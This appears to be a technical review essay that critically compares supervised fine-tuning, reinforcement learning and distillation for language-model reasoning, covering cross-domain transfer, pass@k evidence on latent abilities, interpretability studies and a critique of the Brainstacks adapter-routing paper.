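Under the rule that Chu and colleagues tested, where picture cards count as 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts raised the score by only one point, while adding written reasoning raised it by 80 points. A model trained on reasoning can work through the new card values before producing the formula, which a model trained only on answers has to produce at once. Lin and colleagues say that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported, but the one-point gain doesn't support that claim for this rule.

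So SFT can do as well as RL on these tasks, but RL still contributed to the result, because the reasoning in the SFT data came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had trained with RL on the same games. Some of the RL results they compared against were also poor. The Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles.

### RL on several domains

Most of these studies trained on one or two subjects, which makes it hard to tell what is special about mathematics. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used RL to train separate copies of Qwen2.5 base models, each on 3,000 problems from one of six domains. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on other domains. They improved much less at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation"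 (predicting what a program will do without running it) unless they had trained on that domain.

The researchers attribute this to pretraining. The base models had been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any RL could bring out abilities in those areas. They had been trained on fewer logic grids, so they had to learn that skill during RL. Training on other domains also improved scores more on the easier mathematics and programming tests than on the harder ones, which fits this explanation.

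Differences in answer format could produce a similar pattern. Cheng and colleagues tried to rule this out by training until scores stopped rising and by repeating the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, which follows instructions better. But the domains require different answer layouts, and practice at putting a number in a box may not help a model fill in a grid. On the logic grids, 7B models from three other teams, trained with RL mainly on mathematics or science, scored 1% or less, compared with 39.4% for a model trained on all six domains. The test gives partial credit, so even a poor attempt should earn something. Scores this close to zero suggest that the scoring software couldn't read most of the answers.

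Training on harder mathematics problems improved mathematics scores more but could lower scores in other subjects. A model trained on difficult problems scored 21.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8 for one trained on unfiltered problems, but its score on a test of simple programming was 73.1 rather than 82.3. The two models' scores hardly differed on harder programming problems.

### Is a gain from any training domain transfer?

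In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give exact scores for a similar experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from one of four domains and tested it on all four. Each cell shows the scores at the first and last training steps.

| Training data | MATH500 | GPQA | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
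| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Logic | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

Every kind of training raised MATH500 scores by 18 to 26 points. Yang and colleagues describe mathematical reasoning as highly transferable, and suggest that RL activates what the model learned in pretraining. The gains count as transfer, but they are poor evidence that models learn mathematics from logic puzzles. Only the last 4 to 8 points of the gain seem to depend on training on mathematics.

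Elicitation is the more likely explanation for the rest. Ren and colleagues tested the same untrained model with their own prompt and settings, and it scored 70.8 on MATH500, higher than any of the trained versions in the table. Yang and colleagues report 82.8 for their mathematics-trained model in another table, so mathematics training may still have added something. But since the model could score 70.8 without training, its rise from 36 to 61 after training on logic puzzles didn't require new skills. Random rewards can produce a gain of similar size in some Qwen models.

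The same problem affects the science scores. The model started at 8% to 11% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Training on mathematics or logic roughly doubled or more than doubled its score but still left it below 25%, so those gains may come entirely from more readable answers. Training on mathematics added 9.0 points to both science and logic scores, although Yang and colleagues call science moderately transferable and logic largely domain-specific. Logic looks less transferable mainly because training on logic raises logic scores much more than training on mathematics does.

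*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a gain that more clearly has two causes. Its model was trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, and its MATH-500 score rose from 13% to 55% after SFT and to 65% after RL. The paper attributes the low starting score largely to the base model not following the answer template, which SFT then taught it. It counts only the improvement from RL as transfer.

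The order of training also matters. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, it scored 25.4 in science, compared with 38.3 after training on science alone. Training in the opposite order gave a science score of 40.8. Because 25.4 is almost exactly the level of guessing, the model may have lost its habit of answering in multiple-choice form more than its knowledge of science. The science training used only multiple-choice questions, while mathematics problems usually ask for a value or an expression. Training on science, mathematics and logic together avoided the drop, with scores of 40.0 in science and 80.4 in mathematics.

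### When the teacher matters more than the subject

On-policy distillation combines features of SFT and RL. The student model writes its own answers, as in RL, but a teacher model then scores every token. For each token, the training signal is

signal = log p(token | teacher) − log p(token | student)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is about +0.69, and training makes that token more likely. A negative signal makes it less likely. The signal can be computed without knowing the right answer to the question.

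Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, varied the teacher model and the subject of the training questions separately. In many of their experiments, the teacher and student came from the same base model, but the teacher had received more training. The subject made little difference in these experiments. Students trained only on mathematics questions came close to their teacher's level in programming, and students trained on programming or science questions improved in mathematics.

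One teacher, trained mainly on mathematics, scored lower than the student on GPQA, a science benchmark. With this teacher, the student's GPQA score fell below its starting point whether it practised on mathematics or science questions. With a teacher that was good at science, both kinds of question raised the score to a similar level.

The students can't have learned much science from mathematics questions. More likely, the teacher's corrections changed the students' general habits, such as when to check a step, and the students applied those habits to knowledge they already had. Problems the teacher never solved were as useful as problems it always solved, so the right answers can't have been the important part.

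The subject of the training questions mattered more when the teacher and student came from different base models. These students did consistently better in programming if they had trained on programming questions, and they learned less overall, even from a stronger teacher. Li and colleagues compared the 16 tokens to which each model assigned the highest probability at each position. During training, the overlap between the teacher's list and the student's grew when the two models shared a base, but stayed flat or shrank when they didn't.

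This is a problem for developers who assign a different teacher to each subject. In one experiment, a student had a mathematics teacher built on another base model and a science teacher built on the student's own. Increasing the share of mathematics questions lowered the student's scores on all four mathematics tests. The science teacher was also very good at mathematics, and the student received fewer corrections from it as the share of mathematics questions grew.

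The choice of questions can still matter within a subject. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation with four mathematics questions from one collection matched the mathematics score reached with 3,840 questions from another. The researchers also ran training on single programming questions, some of which improved performance in other domains while others made it worse.

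## Does fine-tuning create a skill or make an existing one easier to reach?

RL mostly makes existing abilities easier to reach, at least on problems the base model can sometimes solve. It can also combine simple skills into procedures that the base model almost never produces. SFT on a stronger model's solutions seems to add more than RL does, although the evidence for this from the models' internals is weaker than it looks.

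### Giving the base model more attempts

If a model has an ability but rarely uses it, it should succeed eventually when it gets enough attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For each problem, they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 10 correct answers in 100, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 67%. A test score is the average over all its problems.

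Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each in 10% of its attempts. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The table shows pass@k in percent.

| Attempts (k) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 41 | 65 | 99 |
| After RL | 45 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Ordinary accuracy has more than quadrupled, but the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

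Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on other problems.

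| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

By the end of training, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 Omni-MATH test problems than the base model when each was allowed 256 attempts per problem (pass@256). After 150 steps, the differences from the base model at pass@256 were a point or less, with some gains and some losses. The paper's claim that base models "consistently surpass" RL-trained ones is therefore too strong, and the losses seem to depend on how long training lasts.

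In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 at least once. An RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one that its starting model never solved, but it failed on four that the starting model had solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model find solutions more reliably without giving it new ways to reason. By contrast, a model trained with SFT on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

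### Lucky guesses and missing answers

With so many attempts, a model can get the right answer by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would solve a given problem within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. On a four-option question, 16 random guesses include the right letter 99% of the time, which makes pass@k almost useless for multiple-choice tests.

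Yue and colleagues read the solutions to check whether correct answers came from valid reasoning. They first removed AIME problems that looked easy to guess. The base model solved seven of the remaining problems, each in fewer than 5% of its attempts. One case was unclear, but they judged that the model had at least one valid solution for five of the other six. The RL-trained model had at least one for four of six problems.

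But one of the two solutions printed as examples of correct reasoning contains errors. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of a set of items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. It subtracts one sum from the other, so the errors cancel and the final answer, 73, is right. The model did set up the right equation, and it noticed that an earlier attempt gave a negative number of residents. So the example shows some ability, but not a correct chain of thought. The programming results are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

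A low pass@1 can also be partly a format problem. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) sampled 256 answers per problem from a small mathematics model and studied the problems it rarely solved. On many of these, RL helped partly because the trained model more often finished with a final answer, which the base model often failed to do.

Pass@k also doesn't count different solutions, because it depends only on the total probability a model gives to correct answers (*What pass@k Cannot Measure*, 2026). A model that could solve a problem in four ways might lose three of them in training and keep the same score.

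### When RL extends what a model can solve

The clearest evidence that RL can produce something new comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew everything the model had seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on chains of symbol replacements, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then used RL to train it to reduce a long string to a single symbol. The reward depended only on the final symbol and on whether the steps were laid out correctly.

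The harder problems used strings whose ordinary solution didn't fit within the 256-token limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned valid shortcuts. For instance, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", it could go from "bae" straight to "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps, so the model can't have copied these shortcuts.

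The pretrained model might have solved some of these problems one step at a time with a higher token limit, so the contrast with it is less striking than it seems. But the shortcuts are new procedures, even though they consist of rules the model could already use. Abdulsalam and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts. Performance improved faster at first but then levelled off, because the model copied every step in those attempts, including invalid ones. GRPO compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem, which discourages steps that are more common in failures. In a test on simplifying logic circuits, RL let Qwen3-4B solve problems within 16 attempts that it had rarely solved in 1,024.

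Other evidence for new abilities uses too few attempts. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent scored higher in two attempts after RL than its base model did in sixteen, and concludes that RL taught it something the base model didn't know. But RL could produce the same result by making existing abilities more reliable. If the base model solved every problem in 5% of its attempts and the trained model in 35%, the base model would score 56% with sixteen attempts and the trained model 58% with two, even though both could solve every problem with enough attempts.

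*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the effect of RL depends on the training before it. RL improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to versions of a model saved during pretraining, but after SFT it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. Prior SFT can't fully explain the earlier losses, since the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had no SFT before RL. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few for the base model to catch up.

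### How far does training move a model?

Huan and colleagues also compared models' internal states before and after training, recording them at every layer as the models processed the same questions. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the states varied most, then measured how far training had moved the average state along them. The table shows this shift, with the average score on non-reasoning tests in the last column.

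| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | Shift, mathematics | Shift, other reasoning | Shift, non-reasoning | Score, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without long reasoning | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |
| SFT with long reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |

The researchers conclude that RL generalizes better because it preserves the model's internal representations. The last two columns don't support this. On non-reasoning tests, SFT with long reasoning shifted the representations almost exactly as much as RL did, but the model scored 32 points lower than with RL. SFT without long reasoning shifted them three times as much but hurt the score less than SFT with long reasoning did.

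SFT changed the model's word choices more than RL did. The researchers used the same method as Lin and colleagues to check how the base model ranked each token that the trained models wrote. In one word problem, 390 tokens had changed rank for the SFT model, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", compared with 15 for the RL model. We should expect this difference even if both models solved the problem in the same way, because SFT trained the model to write like a different model, while RL trained it on its own text. The SFT answers were probably also much longer, which would raise the count.

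Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, compared how much GRPO and SFT change a model's weights. They trained an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B on the same mathematics problems with each method, using solutions by DeepSeek-R1 for SFT. SFT changed the weights roughly 40 to 50 times as much as GRPO. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also about 50 times as high for SFT, because neither method worked well at the other's rate. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which could account for most of the difference.

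They also tested whether it mattered which weights changed. SFT had changed the middle feed-forward layers a lot, and earlier research suggested that these layers store facts. If changing them had damaged the model's knowledge, freezing them during SFT should have prevented the damage. Freezing them raised the GPQA score from 25% to 36%, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 57% with freezing and 58% without. In another run, the researchers trained only the query and key weights, which control what each token attends to and had changed most under both methods. The model's MATH-500 score fell from 35% to 34%, so training only the weights that had changed most wasn't enough to produce the gain.

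The size of a shift doesn't show whether training created a skill, because a large shift may be mostly a change of style and a small one can have a large effect on what a model does. To find out what a particular change does, researchers have to add or remove it and see how the model's behavior changes.

### Early experiments on the inside of fine-tuned models

An early study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024), suggested that fine-tuning builds on what is already in the model. It examined how models track which object is in which box. Fine-tuning on arithmetic improved this ability, but largely the same components tracked the objects before and after. Copying internal states from a fine-tuned model into the base model improved the base model's answers.

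*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning often kept a model's existing abilities and added a thin "wrapper" over them. Models that seemed to have lost an ability could quickly regain it with a little more training. The study used simple tasks, so it wasn't clear whether the same would be true of long reasoning.

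### Steering a base model to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. Their method has three steps:

1. Sort the sentences in the reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result, by looking for recurring patterns in its internal states.
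2. For each category, find a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's next token when added to its internal state.
3. Let the base model write an answer while the reasoning model reads along. Where the two would choose different tokens, identify the category from the reasoning model's internal state and add the matching vector to the base model's.

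The paper then measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closed. It closed 76% on average for models trained with RL. The paper gives 11% for models trained with SFT on another model's solutions, but the figures in its table average 11% only if they include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four SFT models alone average about 8%. Three of the reasoning models came from the same base, which makes them easier to compare. The table shows MATH500 scores in percent.

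| Reasoning model | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model's score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B (RL) | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| R1-Distill 32B (SFT) | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B (SFT, then RL) | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

The researchers conclude that RL teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while SFT teaches it new ones. Control tests on two of the RL-trained models showed that the vectors and the choice between them both matter. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the models perform worse than they did without steering. Choosing categories at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method.

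However, the steered model gets a lot of help, because the reasoning model determines where the base model needs correcting and which correction it needs. The researchers argue that this can't give away the answers because they steer only 5% to 12% of the tokens. But choosing one of 15 vectors conveys up to 3.9 bits, so 30 steered tokens could carry more than 100 bits, and a three-digit answer takes about 10. Such general vectors are unlikely to pass on answers directly, but steering so few tokens doesn't rule it out. The experiment does show that the base model can carry out most of the steps, as long as another model determines when.

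The low figure for SFT is harder to interpret. SFT models imitate another model's wording, which a few vectors may fail to reproduce even if the base model could already do the reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues accept that the limits of their vectors could explain the result. Larger base models also recovered more, which the researchers attribute to those models already being able to do more of the steps.

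### An old signal with a new use

The distinction between old and new abilities can break down even for a single habit. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model drops one approach and tries another. They used a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They ran its chains of thought through the original base model and calculated

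steering vector = average state shortly before backtracking − average state overall

Adding this vector to the reasoning model's internal states made the model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model did not. A second vector, calculated from the reasoning model's own states, pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means the same direction). This second vector didn't make the base model backtrack either.

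The base model therefore already had some internal signal that a change of approach was coming, perhaps because such a signal helps it predict text. It did not have the habit of changing approach itself, and fine-tuning seems to have connected the signal to that behaviour.

The researchers checked that the vector didn't just directly make the word "wait" more likely. Random noise had some effect, but the vector's effect was much larger than that of noise or of vectors for other kinds of reasoning step. However, the signal was often active when no backtracking followed, so it can be only part of the mechanism. The researchers also tested only one reasoning model.

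### How small can the change be?

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many weights as the model. It produced 73% of the gain from full fine-tuning on AIME 2024, 86% on MATH500 and 90% on GPQA. The AIME figure depends on a few questions, since the original model answered 7 correctly (23%), the model with the adapter 15 (50%) and the fully fine-tuned model 18 (60%).

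This fits the idea that the model could already do most of the reasoning, but even a rank-1 adapter can store many facts. The small training set is better evidence, because 1,000 solutions can't teach much mathematics or science to a model that knows none.

A rank-1 adapter also lets researchers see what each of its parts responds to, because each part produces a single number for each token. Ward and colleagues found parts that responded to "Wait" and to mathematical symbols, and one that responded to the numbering in names of molecules. Removing all the parts in the feed-forward layers did much more damage than removing those in the attention layers. But steering the model with individual parts gave inconclusive results and required amplifying them to more than 50 times their normal strength, so it isn't clear that these parts cause the behaviour they respond to.

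### Features shared by two models

A crosscoder is a tool for finding features, recurring patterns in internal states, that two models have in common. It gives each feature one vector in each model, and the lengths of the vectors indicate how much each model uses it:

share = length in tuned model / (length in base model + length in tuned model)

A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally. A share near 1 suggests that fine-tuning added the feature, and a share near 0 suggests that fine-tuning removed it.

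*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used crosscoders to study SFT on chains of thought. It found that SFT reused features shared by the base and fine-tuned models for reasoning, and suppressed features that only the base model had. When the researchers blocked changes to the shared features during training, the reasoning disappeared, but it survived when they blocked changes to the base-only features. This suggests that the model needs to reuse old features to learn to reason, and that the suppression is an avoidable side effect. Adjusting the relevant features in the base model raised its performance by only 3.46%, so most of the gain must come from something else.

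*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and RL on the same mathematics data. SFT appeared to add and remove many features, while RL mostly kept the old ones. However, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) showed that a common type of crosscoder often labels features as new when both models share them. In one reasoning model, 58 of the 59 features labelled as new showed signs of this error. Shi and colleagues used a similar training formula, so they may have overcounted the features that SFT changed.

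They also identified 50 features in Qwen3-4B that RL had strengthened across five question-answering tests. Switching these features off made the RL model fail on 14% to 46% of the questions that only it had answered correctly. Strengthening them in the base model let it answer 21% to 38% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that the base model had the knowledge but wasn't using it.

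This conclusion needs a stronger control. The base model answered all of these questions wrong, so any change to its answers could only raise its score. On a four-option question, switching at random to one of the other three options would give the right answer a third of the time, which is close to most of the reported gains. Strengthening 50 random features would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model, but the paper's main results don't include that test.

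### When is "already there" a testable claim?

A language model gives every possible token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution. In that sense the base model already has every ability, and no experiment could show otherwise. The claim that it already has a particular ability becomes testable when researchers decide in advance how many attempts it gets, how long its answers can be, and what counts as a real solution rather than a lucky guess.

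A test of whether a base model already has a skill should also limit how much outside help the model gets. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure this help in bits. The same measure would be useful in steering experiments, because if a base model succeeds only when a trained model guides it token by token, part of the skill may be in the guidance.

The number of attempts also matters for training. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and RL samples eight answers at a time, only about one group in 12,500 will contain a success to learn from, so for training the model is little different from one that can't solve the problem. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a related limit, that in the worst case a model may need exponentially many rewards to improve much on the base model.

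In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes testing before training whether the model can solve the whole problem in a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step separately. If it can do both, RL should mainly raise pass@1. If it can do only the separate steps, training has to teach it to combine them. If it can't do the steps either, it has to learn those first.

In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could do every step reliably but didn't improve under RL because they never produced a complete solution. After a modest amount of SFT on combined steps, RL worked well.

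## What does it show when medical questions are routed to a mathematics adapter?

It shows that the mathematics adapter helped the model predict the wording of medical answers. This could come from a reasoning skill that works in both subjects or from a change in how the model words short answers. The routing experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, though several of its details favour the second.

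In *Brainstacks*, Abu Ayyash (2026) trained adapters for five domains on one model, then searched for the combination that best predicted the answer to each prompt. For 32 of 33 medical prompts, the search selected the chat and mathematics adapters and left out the medical ones. Abu Ayyash concludes that adapters hold "cognitive primitives", such as numerical reasoning and clear explanation, rather than domain knowledge.

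### How Brainstacks combines its adapters

The base model is the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 12B, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Abu Ayyash trained adapters for chat first, then for code, mathematics, medicine and reasoning, so that each domain could build on the earlier ones. Medicine came after mathematics partly because doctors use mathematics to calculate doses.

Each adapter contains four rank-16 LoRAs and a small router that picks two of them for each token. Every domain has two adapters. Once the first has finished training, its weights stay fixed, and the second trains on the same data to correct the errors that remain. For an input x to one of the model's weight matrices W,

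output = Wx + sum of the frozen adapters' outputs + output of the adapter in training

The paper describes the same process between domains. In that case, the medical adapters would have learned only what the chat, code and mathematics adapters had not already learned.

A further rule keeps new adapters out of the way of old ones. Before each new domain, Abu Ayyash ran 400 examples from earlier domains through the model and recorded what the frozen adapters added at each layer. A standard matrix method then found the 64 directions that accounted for most of those additions. If δ is the new adapter's output and P is the projection onto those directions, training uses

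δ − δP

so the new adapter can't write along them. This is meant to protect what the model learned earlier.

The adapters still interfere with each other when they are all on. With all ten active, a request to reverse a string of text set off mathematical reasoning about permutations. Abu Ayyash therefore needed a way to choose among them, and used this search on pairs of prompts and reference answers:

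1. Measure the token loss on the reference answer with every adapter off.
2. Measure it again with each domain's adapters on alone.
3. Add domains one at a time, keeping an addition only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.01.

The chosen combinations then become training targets for a separate router, which has about 2 million weights and sees only the prompt.

On one medical prompt, the loss fell from 1.412 with no adapters to 0.421 with the chat and mathematics adapters. On another, it fell from 3.470 to 1.364.

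These figures, including the 32 of 33, come from the search, not the finished router. The router's training targets are a blend of 80% search result and 20% domain label. When the search rejects the medical adapters for a medical prompt, their target weight is still 0.2, which is above the 0.12 threshold for loading an adapter. The paper also reports that the finished router switches the mathematics adapters off for prompts that aren't mathematical, and that it gave the medical adapters full weight on a question about body mass index. The title of the finding is therefore a little loose, because the search showed which adapters lower the loss on a known answer, and the system may use different ones.

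### Why the lowest loss can pick the wrong adapter

Suppose a medical answer has 40 tokens, of which 34 are layout and common words and 6 carry the medical fact. The losses below are invented.

| Adapters on | Loss per layout token | Loss per fact token | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.45 |
| Format | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.77 |
| Medical | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.14 |
| Format and medical | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.79 |

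The search picks the format adapter because it has the lowest mean loss, even though it adds no medical knowledge to the base model. The medical adapter raises the joint probability of the six fact tokens by a factor of about 8,000. But to reach a lower mean loss than the format adapter without predicting the layout any better, the medical adapter would have to give each fact token a probability of about 97%.

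The last row matters because the search could also have added the medical adapters to chat and mathematics, but it almost never did. The search can leave out an adapter that has something to offer, because adapters interfere with each other. In this example, the medical adapter improves the facts but spoils some of the layout, so the mean rises only from 0.77 to 0.79 and the search leaves it out.

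The flashcards in Abu Ayyash's test resemble this example. They come from *MEDALPACA* (Han, Adams and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3.5 to rewrite medical students' flashcards as questions and answers. One card asks for a urinary-system risk factor for pyelonephritis, a kidney infection. The answer is "One risk factor for pyelonephritis is vesicoureteral reflux." Only the last two words are new, and the rest restates the question. The share of fact tokens varies because some answers are longer and contain more facts, and because rare medical words usually take several tokens each.

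Other research has found similar problems with average loss. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on correct solutions, written by either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b, to the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems. The training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek solutions and around 0.6 on the gpt-oss solutions. Yet all four models scored higher on average after training on the gpt-oss solutions, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring 50.5% compared with 29.5%. The loss was lower on the DeepSeek solutions because they contained more tokens that were easy to predict. About 55% of their tokens already had a loss below 0.1 before training, and about 75% did afterwards. This study compared losses on two different texts, whereas Abu Ayyash compared adapters on the same text, so it is only indirect evidence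 about Brainstacks.

Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, compared pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They measured how much of the difference in perplexity (a measure calculated from the token loss) came from the words that differed. On two grammar tests, it was at most half. The rest came from other tokens, sometimes even the full stop. Researchers therefore can't assume that the loss reflects the important word even in a four-word sentence, and they should be more careful still with a medical paragraph.

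Looking only at the fact tokens would help, but even then the loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that answers two-way questions with the same confidence c every time. If it is right in a share a of cases, its average loss is

−a × log(c) − (1 − a) × log(1 − c)

A model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.70 has a loss of 0.61. One that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.93, because each confident mistake adds so much to the loss. A search for the lowest loss would therefore pick the less accurate model.

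### Splitting the loss by kind of token

Brainstacks could have checked for this with an existing method for separating the two kinds of token. In *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take 1% of a training set, shuffle the answers so that they no longer match the questions, and fine-tune a copy of the model on this shuffled data. The copy can learn only what the answers have in common. They then compare the copy's loss with the original model's on each token of the correctly matched answers. They call a token boilerplate if the copy's loss is lower, and a reasoning token otherwise.

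The method misclassified fewer than 3% of tokens that were clearly formatting. Giving reasoning tokens more weight in training raised Llama 3 8B's average score on four tool-use tests from 52.5 to 59.3, so the distinction between reasoning and formatting tokens seems to matter in practice.

The method would need one adjustment for flashcards. When the answers are shuffled, a word copied from the question, such as "pyelonephritis", no longer matches the question, so the method would count it as a fact. An adapter that only taught the model to restate the question would then seem to have taught it medicine. A program could easily avoid this by putting words that also appear in the question into a third group. Another option is to replace tokens one at a time and check whether the answer is still right, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025)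 does for worked solutions.

Abu Ayyash reports only the mean for each answer, so we don't know which tokens improved, but the second example gives a hint. Its mean loss of 3.470 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% per token, which is very low for plain English that mostly restates a question. Gemma apparently gave higher probability to a different kind of reply.

The prompt format may be one reason. Abu Ayyash removed all chat markers from the training data, including those that surrounded each turn in Gemma's earlier training. If the flashcard prompts also lacked these markers, any adapter trained on unmarked text could have lowered the loss by adapting the model to that format.

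### Did the medical adapters get a fair test?

The test used flashcards, but the medical adapters in the Gemma system had trained on other kinds of text. Abu Ayyash first tried training on flashcards, but the model overfitted within 50 steps, which Abu Ayyash attributes to short and repetitive examples. The replacements were multiple-choice exam questions, long chains of reasoning about medical cases, and questions about research papers. An adapter trained to discuss five options at length will probably predict a one-sentence answer badly, however much medical knowledge it contains. The chat adapters, by contrast, had trained on ordinary answers.

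An earlier version of the system supports this explanation. It used the much smaller TinyLlama 1.1B, and its medical adapters did train on the flashcards. On flashcards held out of training, they cut the loss from 1.526 to 0.663. This suggests that medical adapters can predict flashcards very well when the format matches, but it doesn't prove that they learned medical facts, since they also learned the style of the cards.

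The training order may have put the medical adapters at a further disadvantage. If chat, code and mathematics training had already taught the model to give a tidy answer, the medical adapters did not need to learn it again. The rule about directions could even have prevented them from learning it, because the chat adapters were trained earlier and could use the directions that affect wording first. Step 2 of the search then used the medical adapters without the others.

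The size of this disadvantage is unclear. The 64 directions are only 1.7% of the 3,840 available, although they are the ones the older adapters used most. The separation was also incomplete. At one layer, the main directions of the mathematics and reasoning adapters had a cosine similarity of 0.54, which Abu Ayyash attributes to shared training data.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether the older adapters were on during training. It describes new domains as training on top of old ones, but also says that each domain's adapters, tested alone, match their training-time loss exactly. These claims are hard to reconcile for any domain after the first. In the TinyLlama system, the flashcard loss at the end of medical training is 0.663 in one table and 1.234 in another, which was measured with all the adapters trained so far on. If each domain actually trained alone, training did encourage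 the medical adapters to learn layout, and only the rule about directions limited this.

### Could a reasoning skill have helped?

A reasoning skill had little opportunity to help in this test. The search measures how well the model predicts an answer it is given, so the model never writes out any reasoning. A habit of working step by step, one of the primitives Abu Ayyash attributes to the mathematics adapters, therefore couldn't have produced a chain of thought.

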